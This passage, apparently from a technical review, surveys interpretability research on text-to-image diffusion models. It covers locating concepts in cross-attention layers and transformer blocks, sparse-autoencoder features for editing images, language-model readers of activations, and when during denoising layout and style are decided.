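| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
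|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (16 cross-attention layers) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney (16) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (16) | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70) | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt |

The groups are small: two layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, three in 2.1, and in SDXL three for style and five for objects. If SDXL's layers are numbered in processing order, as the smaller models' are, layer 15 is in the block whose removal changed the composition of SDXL Turbo's pictures, and layer 45 is in the block whose removal took away their colour and texture.

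OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator. Its sites match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer from this that the sites' location depends more on architecture than on training data. But OpenJourney's inherited weights would explain the match at least as well, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net and different sites.

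In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers that control an attribute for particular prompts, but none that control it across all prompts. The layers for "the British monarch" start at layer 6, and those for "the President of the United States" at 12. Those for Van Gogh's style also start at 12, but those for Monet's start at 16. This model therefore has no single "style layer", which averaging the results over artists would have hidden.

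Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from the other four models, with one picture in each pair made using the second prompt in the chosen layers and the other made without it. They saw a change in 92.58% of cases, counting any rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 86.67% of the ratings for facts but only 37.50% for style. The raters knew which picture was altered, and they saw no pictures altered at other layers for comparison. The sweep over all groups is therefore better evidence for the locations than the ratings.

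### Why cross-attention mattered in one study and not the other

The 2023 study found cross-attention almost irrelevant, while LocoGen, a year later, showed that a few cross-attention layers controlled the content. These results can both be correct because the methods measure different effects. Causal tracing measures an indirect effect, which is how much of a name's influence on the image can pass through one layer when the name is corrupted everywhere else. LocoGen measures a direct effect, which is how the image changes when a few layers receive different text and the rest receive the original text.

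Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, all of which receive the prompt. When causal tracing restores one layer in a corrupted run, the other 15 still receive a corrupted version of the artist's name. Suppose layers 8 and 9 form one of Heimersheim and Nanda's "and" gates, so that Van Gogh's style appears only if both layers receive his name. Causal tracing then gives each layer a score near zero, whereas LocoGen removes the style by changing both layers in an otherwise clean run.

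LocoGen would miss an "or" gate whose layers lie far apart, because it replaces the prompt only in neighbouring layers. It also tests only cross-attention. The layers it identifies are where a word affects the image, but the layers that produce a style's swirling brushstrokes may be elsewhere.

### Attention heads, and directions within them

Each of these layers contains several attention heads. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1 for 34 visual concepts, including materials, animals and geometric patterns. GPT-4o supplied ten words for each concept. The model then generated 2,100 images in 50 steps each. At every step, they picked one word per concept at random and computed how strongly the image positions in each head would attend to it. The concept with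 the highest average attention in a head got one point for that head. After all 105,000 steps, each concept had a list of 128 scores, which they call its head relevance vector.

These scores are only correlations, so Park and colleagues tested them by weakening a growing number of heads in order of relevance, multiplying each head's attention to the meaningful words in the prompt by −2. When they began with the heads most relevant to materials, an object's copper look was gone by the eleventh head. When they began with the least relevant, the copper remained visible until they had weakened 71. CLIP scores for nine concepts followed the same pattern. Multiplying by −2 is a drastic change, since it reverses and doubles a head's contribution from those words, but both orders use the same factor, so general damage cannot easily explain the gap.

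The scores also help with ambiguous words. Stable Diffusion may draw lavender flowers when the prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues rescaled each head's attention to the word by twice the intended concept's vector minus the unwanted concept's vector. This reduced misinterpretations from 63.0% to 15.9%.

A head can take part in many concepts, which is why Bae and colleagues looked for smaller units. A head multiplies the vector c of each prompt token by a fixed matrix, and attention determines how much of the result each image position receives. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple components:

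W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Component i measures how much of the direction uᵢ the text contains, multiplies that by σᵢ, and writes the result into the image representation along the direction vᵢ. To find the components for Van Gogh, one takes the average token vectors of "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and "a mountain" and computes

σᵢ (c_style · uᵢ − c_plain · uᵢ)

for every component of every head. With σᵢ = 3 and dot products of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, the score is 1.2. The matrices are the same at every denoising step, so this ranking requires no images.

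In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the important components often did not have the largest σᵢ. The components for Van Gogh and Monet partly overlapped, but most concepts shared few components. When Bae and colleagues kept only the components for an artist and set the rest to zero, the model produced stylistic patterns without a scene. Keeping only the components for nudity produced complete human figures. Removing the top 15–20% of the components for nudity eliminated nudity from the paper's example pictures, but removing more than 30% could damage image quality.

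They also compared this removal with existing methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts written to elicit nudity. Setting the top 20% of components to zero reduced the share of prompts for which a detector found nudity from 25.03% to 4.24% in one benchmark. In a harder benchmark, the rate fell from 97.89% to 41.05%, while the best competing method lowered it to 10.53%. The components clearly carry much of the concept. But a fifth is not a very small share of the components through which the prompt affects the image, and the failures on the harder prompts suggest that the selection missed some of the concept.

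### Localisation in diffusion transformers

Many diffusion transformers have no separate cross-attention layers in which to swap a prompt. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, used a measure that works for any attention between text and image. For text token j and image token i it is

‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼʰ · vⱼʰWₒʰ ‖

where aᵢⱼʰ is the attention weight in head h, and vⱼʰWₒʰ is what that head writes when it attends fully to the token. Unlike an attention map, this measure takes account of what a head writes. They averaged it over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and selected the K blocks where the target words contributed most. To check the selection, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, replacing "the Batman" with "a character", for example. In FLUX, where the text changes from block to block, this takes two runs. They overwrote the text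 input of the selected blocks in one run with that from the other.

The results varied widely between models and concepts. In SANA, a transformer built for efficiency, a narrow set of blocks carried most of the knowledge, while in PixArt-α it was spread more widely. In FLUX, the neutral prompt suppressed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more than animals. In PixArt-α, intervening on four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. As in DeepFloyd, the claim that style is in certain layers is therefore an average over artists.

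The size of a word's contribution to a block is only a proxy for its effect on the picture. Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking of blocks by contribution with an exhaustive test of every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best run reduced the CLIP score by 0.0232, and the six blocks chosen by contribution reduced it by 0.0194, or 84% as much. On a measure of style similarity, the figure was 86%. The ranking is about 28 times faster to compute than the exhaustive test, but it did not find the six blocks with the largest effect.

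Yamamoto and colleagues searched at a finer scale in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They scored 1,375 components that write to the image stream: MLPs, bias terms and attention heads, with separate scores for what a head takes from text and from image tokens. Swapping every component in turn would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap from gradients. Take two runs with the same noise, one for "red door" and one for "blue door", and let M measure how strongly the language model they had trained to answer questions about activations favours "red" over "blue". The score of a component is

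(output in the red run − output in the blue run) · ∂M/∂output

so a component scores highly if its output differs between the runs and M is sensitive to that difference. A single gradient can mislead when the effect is not linear, and they averaged it over 32 points between the two inputs.

They then did real swaps on the components with the highest scores. They tested five attributes: door colour, render style, saturation, wetness and the main subject. GPT-5.6 Luna judged which value of the attribute the new picture had.

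| Components swapped | Highest scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 86.3% | 12.5% |

About 2% of the components were usually enough to change the attribute. This is strong causal evidence, although the experiment covers only one model and no human checked the judge. Some of the selected components are not specific to one attribute. MLPs in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute, while the other top-ranked components varied. A change in the first block reaches all 23 blocks after it, so its MLP can matter for door colour even if the model represents colour elsewhere.

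### Details that the prompt leaves open

All these experiments concern content that the prompt names. The prompt "a photo of a person", however, contains no word for gender that one could trace or replace. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated pictures from such prompts, labelled them with a classifier, and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the label. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after self-attention were generally more accurate than those after cross-attention, and accuracy peaked near the bottleneck.

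They then steered the model along the probes' directions in the same blocks, after either cross-attention or self-attention. The aim was to generate men and women equally often, and they measured the distance from that target, where 0 is perfect. The distance was 0.564 without steering, 0.365 with steering after cross-attention, and 0.085 with steering after self-attention. Similarity to the original pictures was almost the same in both cases (0.863 and 0.856), so a stronger overall change does not explain the difference. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race.

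Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice comes from the random starting noise. Self-attention would then make local cues consistent, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another. They have not tested this mechanism directly, but it fits LocoGen's results, since an attribute named in the prompt enters through cross-attention, while an unnamed one has to come from the image itself.

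They also argue that the model handles the two cases by distinct mechanisms, because probes could often tell activations for "a photo of a man" from those for a man who appeared without being asked for. The accuracy for that pair was only 62%, where chance would give 50%. Steering directions learned from specific prompts also balanced gender about as well as those learned from general ones (0.087 and 0.089), so any difference in mechanism mattered little for this intervention.

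### Is the located layer the best place to edit?

The most direct evidence that this control can be localized comes from DiffQuickFix, an edit that worked only in the one causal layer of the text encoder. After locating the relevant cross-attention layers with LocoGen, Basu and colleagues applied a similar closed-form edit, LocoEdit. It changes those layers' key and value matrices so that "Van Gogh" produces the keys and values of a neutral phrase. LocoEdit worked in both versions of Stable Diffusion, in OpenJourney and in SDXL. For some objects and facts, the local edit succeeded but editing all the layers produced wrong images.

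LocoEdit failed in DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found the layers to edit. The likely cause is the T5 text encoder, whose attention runs in both directions, so tokens after "Van Gogh" also carry information about him. LocoEdit changes the layers' response only to the last token of the name, so it would miss that information.

Zarei and colleagues also used localization to choose which blocks of PixArt-α to retrain. To teach the model a particular dog from a few photographs, they updated nine of its 28 blocks. The resulting model followed prompts and preserved other breeds better than one retrained in full. Updating five blocks removed an artist's style about as well as full retraining, with less harm to other content and about 30% less memory. But they compared the chosen blocks only with all blocks, so some of the benefit may come from changing less of the model. Retraining the same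 number of other blocks would show whether the choice of blocks matters.

Zaleska and colleagues did make such a comparison in SDXL, where they steered "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama.

| Self-attention layers steered | Pictures changed to Obama | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

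The selected layers did much better than random ones, although the random layers still succeeded half the time. Steering the random layers also changed the pictures less, so stronger steering might have narrowed the gap. A fair test would adjust the strength until both sets changed the pictures equally, as Yamamoto and colleagues did when they compared steering methods.

The best layers to edit also depend on whether the model is steered or retrained. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, self-attention was clearly better for steering. When Zaleska and colleagues retrained weights instead, self-attention was better for gender (0.463 against 0.535, where lower is better) but worse for age (0.770 against 0.681) and race (0.524 against 0.449). For age, retraining self-attention left the model slightly further from the target than the original, which scored 0.752. A location confirmed only by steering is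 therefore not a reliable guide to where to retrain.

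## Can sparse autoencoders find features that change the image in predictable ways?

To use causal tracing, LocoGen or attribution patching, researchers first choose an attribute to study, such as Van Gogh's style or the colour of a door. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations without choosing attributes or providing labels. The SAE produces a dictionary of thousands of directions, whose meanings researchers then have to work out. A direction helps to explain image generation only if it has a recognisable meaning and adding it to the activations changes the image accordingly.

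### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients s, one for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act))

ĥ = W_dec · s + b_pre

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is b_pre plus a sum of at most k directions, each multiplied by its coefficient.

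Suppose each activation h consists of two numbers and the dictionary holds three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with h. For h = (3.1, 3.9), the scores are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With k = 1, only the third feature remains, and the decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (2.99, 3.98), which is close to h. Either of the other features alone would have given zero for one of the two numbers.

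This dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers. Real dictionaries do too, to allow for superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons. So many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, but in a long activation, many can be close to it. Surkov and colleagues quote a bound showing that activations of 1,280 numbers have room for at least 1.8 million directions of length 1 whose dot products with one another are no larger than 0.3. Such directions interfere little as long as only a few are active at once.

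Training minimises the error of the reconstruction, with an extra term:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32) · ‖h − ĥ_aux‖²

The extra term deals with dead features. A feature that never gets into the top k has no effect on ĥ, so the first term doesn't train it, and it can stay useless for the rest of training. Surkov and colleagues count a feature as dead if its coefficient was zero for the last 10 million training examples. ĥ_aux is a second reconstruction made from the 256 dead features with the highest scores, and the extra term trains these features until some become useful.

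A low value of this loss shows only that a few directions at a time can rebuild the activations. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature has a meaning or affects the image, so each of these needs a separate test.

### A dictionary for SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on the four of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention transformer blocks whose removal changed the image most. They ran the model for one step on 1.5 million captions and recorded what each block adds to the residual stream. Each recording is a 16 × 16 grid of 1,280-dimensional vectors, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. Each block had its own dictionary of 5,120 features, shared by all positions in the image, and no features were dead at the end of training.

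A larger k reconstructs the activations better but makes each description longer to read. With k = 10, a description uses 0.2% of the dictionary, and the reconstructions explain 59% to 74% of the variance in the activations, depending on the block. With k = 20, they explain 67% to 79%. The benchmark experiments used k = 160, about 3% of the dictionary.

The unexplained part affects the picture. When the k = 10 reconstruction replaced the real output of one block, the images changed by an average LPIPS distance of 0.26. Surkov and colleagues therefore intervened by adding the feature to the original activation.

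### Painting with features

To paint a feature into a picture, a user marks a region with a brush. If u is what the block adds at row i and column j of the grid, the intervention replaces it with

u′ᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ + α · Mᵢⱼ · f

where f is the feature's direction, α is the strength, and M is 1 inside the marked region and 0 elsewhere. In a 512 × 512 picture, each position covers 32 × 32 pixels. With a feature for tiger texture, for example, Surkov and colleagues gave tiger fur to a pirate's face, and to a cat everywhere except its ears.

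They also studied the features that were most active for the prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In the block that influences composition, weakening one feature removed strings of lights from the background, and weakening another removed people. In the block that influences colour and texture, strengthening and weakening a feature often had opposite effects. For example, adjusting one feature made things bluer in one direction and more orange in the other.

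The prompt already describes a party, so these edits do not show what a feature can do by itself. To test this, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and replaced everything the block adds with a single feature. Composition features often produced objects related to their meaning, while colour and texture features produced images resembling patterned surfaces.

The two blocks also differ in how far an edit spreads. Surkov and colleagues strengthened features and measured the change in each pixel's colour, where the largest possible change is 765. For colour and texture features, the average was 68.6 inside the area where the feature was active and 21.9 outside it. For composition features it was 101.4 inside and 78.7 outside, so an edit to one object changed most of the picture. (The caption of their table has inside and outside the other way round, which contradicts the text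 and is probably a slip.)

### Moving features from one picture to another

Painted examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. It covers nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Each test moves a limited number of features between two runs with the same starting noise and nearly the same prompt, as in the earlier example of making a bunny more like a pig.

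To choose the features, they averaged each one's coefficient over the pig and over the bunny. They then ranked the features by

(share of the total in the pig) − (share of the total in the bunny)

If a feature for snouts made up 8% of the pig's total and 1% of the bunny's, it would score 0.07. In most categories, the intervention adds the highest-ranked features to the bunny's run and subtracts the lowest-ranked ones.

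They compared this with two alternatives. One moved individual neurons, ranked in a similar way. The other was activation steering, which uses no dictionary and instead adds everything the blocks computed for the pig and subtracts everything they computed for the bunny.

In eight of the nine categories, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than either alternative did for the same amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object. When Surkov and colleagues tried to remove a laptop from a lion's table, the laptop tended to reappear elsewhere in the picture. Subtracting features from one region doesn't stop the model from drawing the object in another, because the prompt still includes it.

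These results favour SAE features, but they do not show that editing requires a dictionary. Plain steering was also highly effective, and the SAE results approached those of plain steering as more features were transferred. This is expected, because transferring every feature is the same as transferring the whole activation, apart from reconstruction error. A dictionary helps by letting the experimenter transfer only part of the difference between two activations and see which part it is. The benchmark also tests only transfer from a picture that already contains the desired content, not whether someone could find a "snout" feature in the dictionary and use it to add a snout to any picture.

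### Composition, detail and style

The features chosen in RIEBench also show what each block contributes. For edits to colour, material, background and style, most features came from a late block that users of the model already called the style block. For the other five kinds of edit, most came from the block just before it, which Surkov and colleagues call the detail block. The detail block has features for party decorations and the lower jaws of animals, among others, and painting them works best where the context already fits.

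Few of the selected features came from the composition block, although removing the block or painting with its features changes images dramatically. This may be because the benchmark compares two runs with the same noise and nearly the same prompt. Their compositions are already similar, so the block has little to transfer. The number of features selected from a block therefore measures how much it contributes to these particular edits, not its overall importance.

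The role of the fourth block, at the U-Net's bottleneck, remains unclear. Many of its features are active in recognisable places, such as the left side of faces or the border of the image, but changing them has only subtle effects. Surkov and colleagues tentatively propose that the composition block sets the overall arrangement, the bottleneck encodes something more abstract, the detail block adds local details, and the style block fills in colour and texture.

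A separate measurement supports the last of these roles. If a feature represents a colour, the regions where it is active should have similar colours. The average distance from a feature's mean colour was 73.8 for the style block and about 85 to 86 for the other three blocks. This difference is small compared with the variation between features, so many style features must represent something other than a single colour.

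### From one step to many

The dictionaries also work in settings they were not trained for. Surkov and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to SDXL Turbo running for four steps and to the original SDXL running for 20. Across 100 generated images, the explained variance stayed high throughout, and the set of active features soon changed little from one step to the next. Features could also change SDXL's images in the expected way, once the intervention accounted for guidance.

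SDXL Turbo began as a copy of SDXL, which makes the transfer to SDXL less surprising. The transfer still suggests that distillation left many of the original directions intact. It also means that researchers can find features with little computation in a one-step model and then test them in the slower one. But a dictionary trained on a single step could miss features that are active only at other noise levels, so some researchers have built SAEs that account for the step.

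### Dictionaries for FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], again in one step. They recorded the image tokens' residual stream, mainly after the last of the two-stream blocks, and trained each SAE on 30 million vectors. Their first attempts failed because more than 99% of the features were dead, even though the reconstructions explained over 60% of the variance.

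The cause was that most of the variance in FLUX.1's residual stream lies along a few dozen directions. If activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, a 10% error adds 1 to the squared error along the larger direction and only 0.01 along the smaller. The autoencoder therefore learns the larger direction and neglects the smaller one, even if the smaller one represents a concept such as hats. Shabalin and colleagues solved this by whitening the activations, which means rotating and rescaling them so that every direction varies equally. Fewer than 30% of the features were then dead. Explained variance had hidden the problem because a dictionary can score well on it while describing only a small part of what the model represents.

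They also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which takes less compute and builds a dictionary in minutes. The dictionary's entries are activations taken straight from the data. The program goes through the recorded activations and adds one whenever the existing entries reconstruct it poorly. ITDA has no trained encoder, so a search procedure finds the coefficients. A researcher can trace each entry to a particular place in a particular image.

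At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally gave better reconstructions than the SAE. The two methods scored about equally when a vision-language model judged how well a short description fitted each feature. But when Shabalin and colleagues inspected the features by hand, they found that ITDA's entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not reflect this difference because a short description can fit "blue areas" as well as "hats", but a feature for hats is more useful to someone who wants to know how the model draws one.

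Steering was less successful than in SDXL Turbo. A feature for anime style changed pictures made from the prompt "A cartoon" but not those made from "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. Adding them at all seven steps caused visible artifacts, so Shabalin and colleagues stopped adding them after the fifth. They suggest that a feature from a later layer has little effect when it is unrelated to the image already forming in earlier layers.

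Surkov and colleagues reported clearer effects in FLUX.1, from an SAE trained on what the same layer adds to the residual stream. But they added the feature's direction to the output of that layer and again at every later one, so the effects are weaker evidence of what the layer does by itself. Neither study measured steering in FLUX.1 with a benchmark like RIEBench, so the evidence on whether features change its images predictably is still a set of examples, including some failures.

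### Naming thousands of features

With 5,120 features in each of four blocks, there are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use vision-language models to name them. They usually show the model images in which a feature is active. For the composition block, Surkov and colleagues gave GPT-4o 14 images per feature: five in which the feature was inactive, four with increasing activation, and five with the highest activation. GPT-4o returned names such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles".

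They then checked the names in three ways:

- **Fit.** The CLIP similarity between a name and images that strongly activate the feature averaged 0.21. For random images it was 0.12, and for an image generated from the name itself it was 0.25.
- **Sensitivity.** They picked the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each name. The feature was active somewhere in 60% of the resulting pictures, against 6% for random prompts.
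- **Effect.** They activated each feature by itself with an empty prompt. The similarity between the name and the resulting picture was 0.19, almost as high as for the images that had supplied the name.

The last result is the most relevant to prediction because GPT-4o had not seen the empty-prompt pictures. It suggests that, on average, a composition feature's name predicts what the feature produces. Surkov and colleagues found the automatic names unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose effects are subtler.

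Shabalin and colleagues used one prompt to have Gemini 2.0 Flash describe a feature and another to judge whether the highlighted part of a picture fitted the description. Because the judging step used only the strongest activations, a feature could get a high score for hats even if its weaker activations had nothing to do with hats. They also warn that the procedure may give high scores to features for simple properties such as colour.

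Researchers can also name a feature by its effect on the image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They generated pictures with and without each feature and asked a vision-language model what had changed. The answers included "neon", "elderly" and "blonde hair". Adding the name to the prompt raised the steered picture's CLIP similarity to the text from 0.216 to 0.228. They take this as confirmation of the names, but the original picture had a similarity of 0.264 to the original prompt, so steering lowered the similarity by more than adding the name raised it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, steering was much harder and many features had no clear meaning.

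*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a method similar to the empty-prompt test to networks that interpret images. It activates one feature while the network processes a blank white image, and a language model connected to the network describes what the image appears to show.

Someone editing a picture starts with a word and needs to find the matching feature. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the image patches that most strongly activate each feature of a diffusion transformer and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, places images and text in a common space. A text query then retrieves the feature whose average is closest. A contrastive version of this search found features that changed the chosen region more effectively, but it did not consistently preserve the rest of the picture better. Xu and colleagues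 chose the best steering strength separately for each case, so the results show what a feature can do after tuning, not on the first attempt.

### Asking a language model about the activations

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to answer a question only after they find and interpret the relevant features. In November 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues published a more direct method. They trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small convolutional network compresses the generator's 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors, which go into the input of Llama-3.1-8B where words normally would. Training used about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs from 500,000 generated images.

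Some questions are about facts stated in the prompt, and others are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter A. The table gives accuracy at step 6 of 28, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| What the answering model receives | Facts in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations from a different image | 22.2% | 37.5% |
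| The estimated finished picture at step 6 | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The third row comes from a separate vision-language model of similar size, which recovered less information from the blurred picture than the trained reader did from the activations. For the details left open, the trained reader also did better than a vision-language model given both the picture and the prompt, so access to the prompt cannot explain its advantage.

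The trained reader's 55% accuracy is less impressive for facts in the prompt, because language models that read the prompt directly answered roughly 80% to 90% of these questions correctly. Either the image tokens no longer hold some of that information in a readable form, or the trained reader fails to extract it. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that low accuracy cannot distinguish between the two.

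Their steering experiments show that the reader has learned something about how activations affect the picture. The most specific experiment restricted the change in weights to eight attention heads and other small components. Averaged over four attributes, steering succeeded for 34% of pictures with the components identified for the attribute, 17% with those identified for a different attribute, and 8% with random components. This supports the choice of components, although about two thirds of the attempts using the identified components failed.

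Each reader took about nine days to train on one graphics processor, and its accuracy fell at steps far from the one it was trained on. There were no human checks, but two automatic judges agreed on over 90% of its answers, which is some reassurance. The method also depends on asking the right question, whereas a dictionary can reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. Each dictionary feature also comes with a direction that a researcher can add or remove. Steering with the reader required a separate round of training for each attribute, because an answer such as "dark green" doesn't provide a direction.

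### Does anyone need a dictionary?

Training a dictionary makes sense if individual neurons are too confusing to study, as they seemed to be in 2023. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured over half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2. The best-known example of a confusing neuron in a vision model was one in InceptionV1, a photograph classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

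In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of Goodfire argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons should read it back from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

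Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. Many responses that seem unrelated have a shared history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

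The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other work on language models supports parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron adds "John" in response to both a Gospel writer and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, which seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer language models about as well as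 trained methods do.

Even if each neuron is easy to understand, an explanation may need too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. This makes it less likely that neurons will give short explanations of large models, though it does not contradict Cammarata's claim about individual neurons.

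None of this evidence comes from image generators, where dictionaries have done better in the available comparisons. Surkov and colleagues took images that strongly activate the same feature or neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar they are to one another.

| Block of SDXL Turbo | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
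| Style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. Features scored higher than neurons in every block, though only slightly at the bottleneck, and neurons also scored well above random images. Because this measure compares whole images, a neuron that reliably detects a small pattern in otherwise different scenes gets a low score. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues also found that neurons were generally less interpretable than SAE features, but a few neurons had exceptionally high scores and responded to connected areas with a consistent meaning.

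Features have a clearer advantage on RIEBench, which measures their effect on the picture. However, the comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because an SAE feature describes a block's whole output, including what its attention layers contribute, while the neurons come only from the block's ten MLP layers. An edit that depends on attention would be hard to make with neurons, even if their meanings were clear. Shone and Dunlap also point out that a neuron may add the same thing in contexts that look unrelated, and the scores for what activates a neuron don't test for this.

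Dictionaries are currently the slightly better-supported choice for diffusion models, but there is little reason to think that the models' neurons are too entangled to interpret. A fairer comparison would test neurons and features in the same way. Like a dictionary feature, each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, so an experimenter could add that direction to a region of an image, use a vision-language model to label the change, and check whether the label predicts the effect in new images. Comparing neurons and features at the same LPIPS distance would show whether the dictionary is worth training.

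## When during denoising is each part of the image decided?

A dictionary trained on one step of SDXL Turbo cannot show how a picture develops. Stable Diffusion normally takes dozens of steps. To find out when the layout, the style or a detail is settled, researchers can check how early the finished picture can be predicted from the activations, or they can change something at a given step and see whether the finished picture changes. The two methods can give different answers, because a layout that is predictable at the first step may still be easy to change at the tenth.

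### Reading the layout at the first step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run. Using 200,000 captions, they recorded what three cross-attention blocks at or near the bottleneck add to the residual stream. Each SAE had 5,120 features, as in Surkov and colleagues' work.

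To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 other captions and had existing vision models name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline by more than 50%. They then predicted an outline for each noun in a new picture's prompt by looking up the labels of the most active features at each position and marking the positions whose labels were close in meaning to the noun.

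At the first step, the outlines predicted from the bottleneck overlapped the real ones by about 26% on average, although the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable yet. The overlap rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off. By comparison, marking the whole image gave about 20% in Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, which used different pictures. The first step therefore gives an object's rough location at best. Similarly, in the examples in *Rectify Then Diffuse* (2026), the decoded image is still mostly noise at steps 5 and 10, but the attention maps already differ by region according to the prompt.

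### What each stage can still change

Tinaz and colleagues then intervened at the bottleneck during the first 40% of the run, the next 40% or the last 20%. To test control of the layout, they tried to confine each of ten objects, including a bee, a book and a dog, to one quarter of the picture. Inside that quarter, they added the directions of the features labelled with the object, and they subtracted them everywhere else. A segmentation model then located the object's centre in the finished picture.

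To test control of style, they added a single feature at every position. The three features they tried represented a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings. They ran the test on 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels at all.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter (chance 25%) | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
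|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

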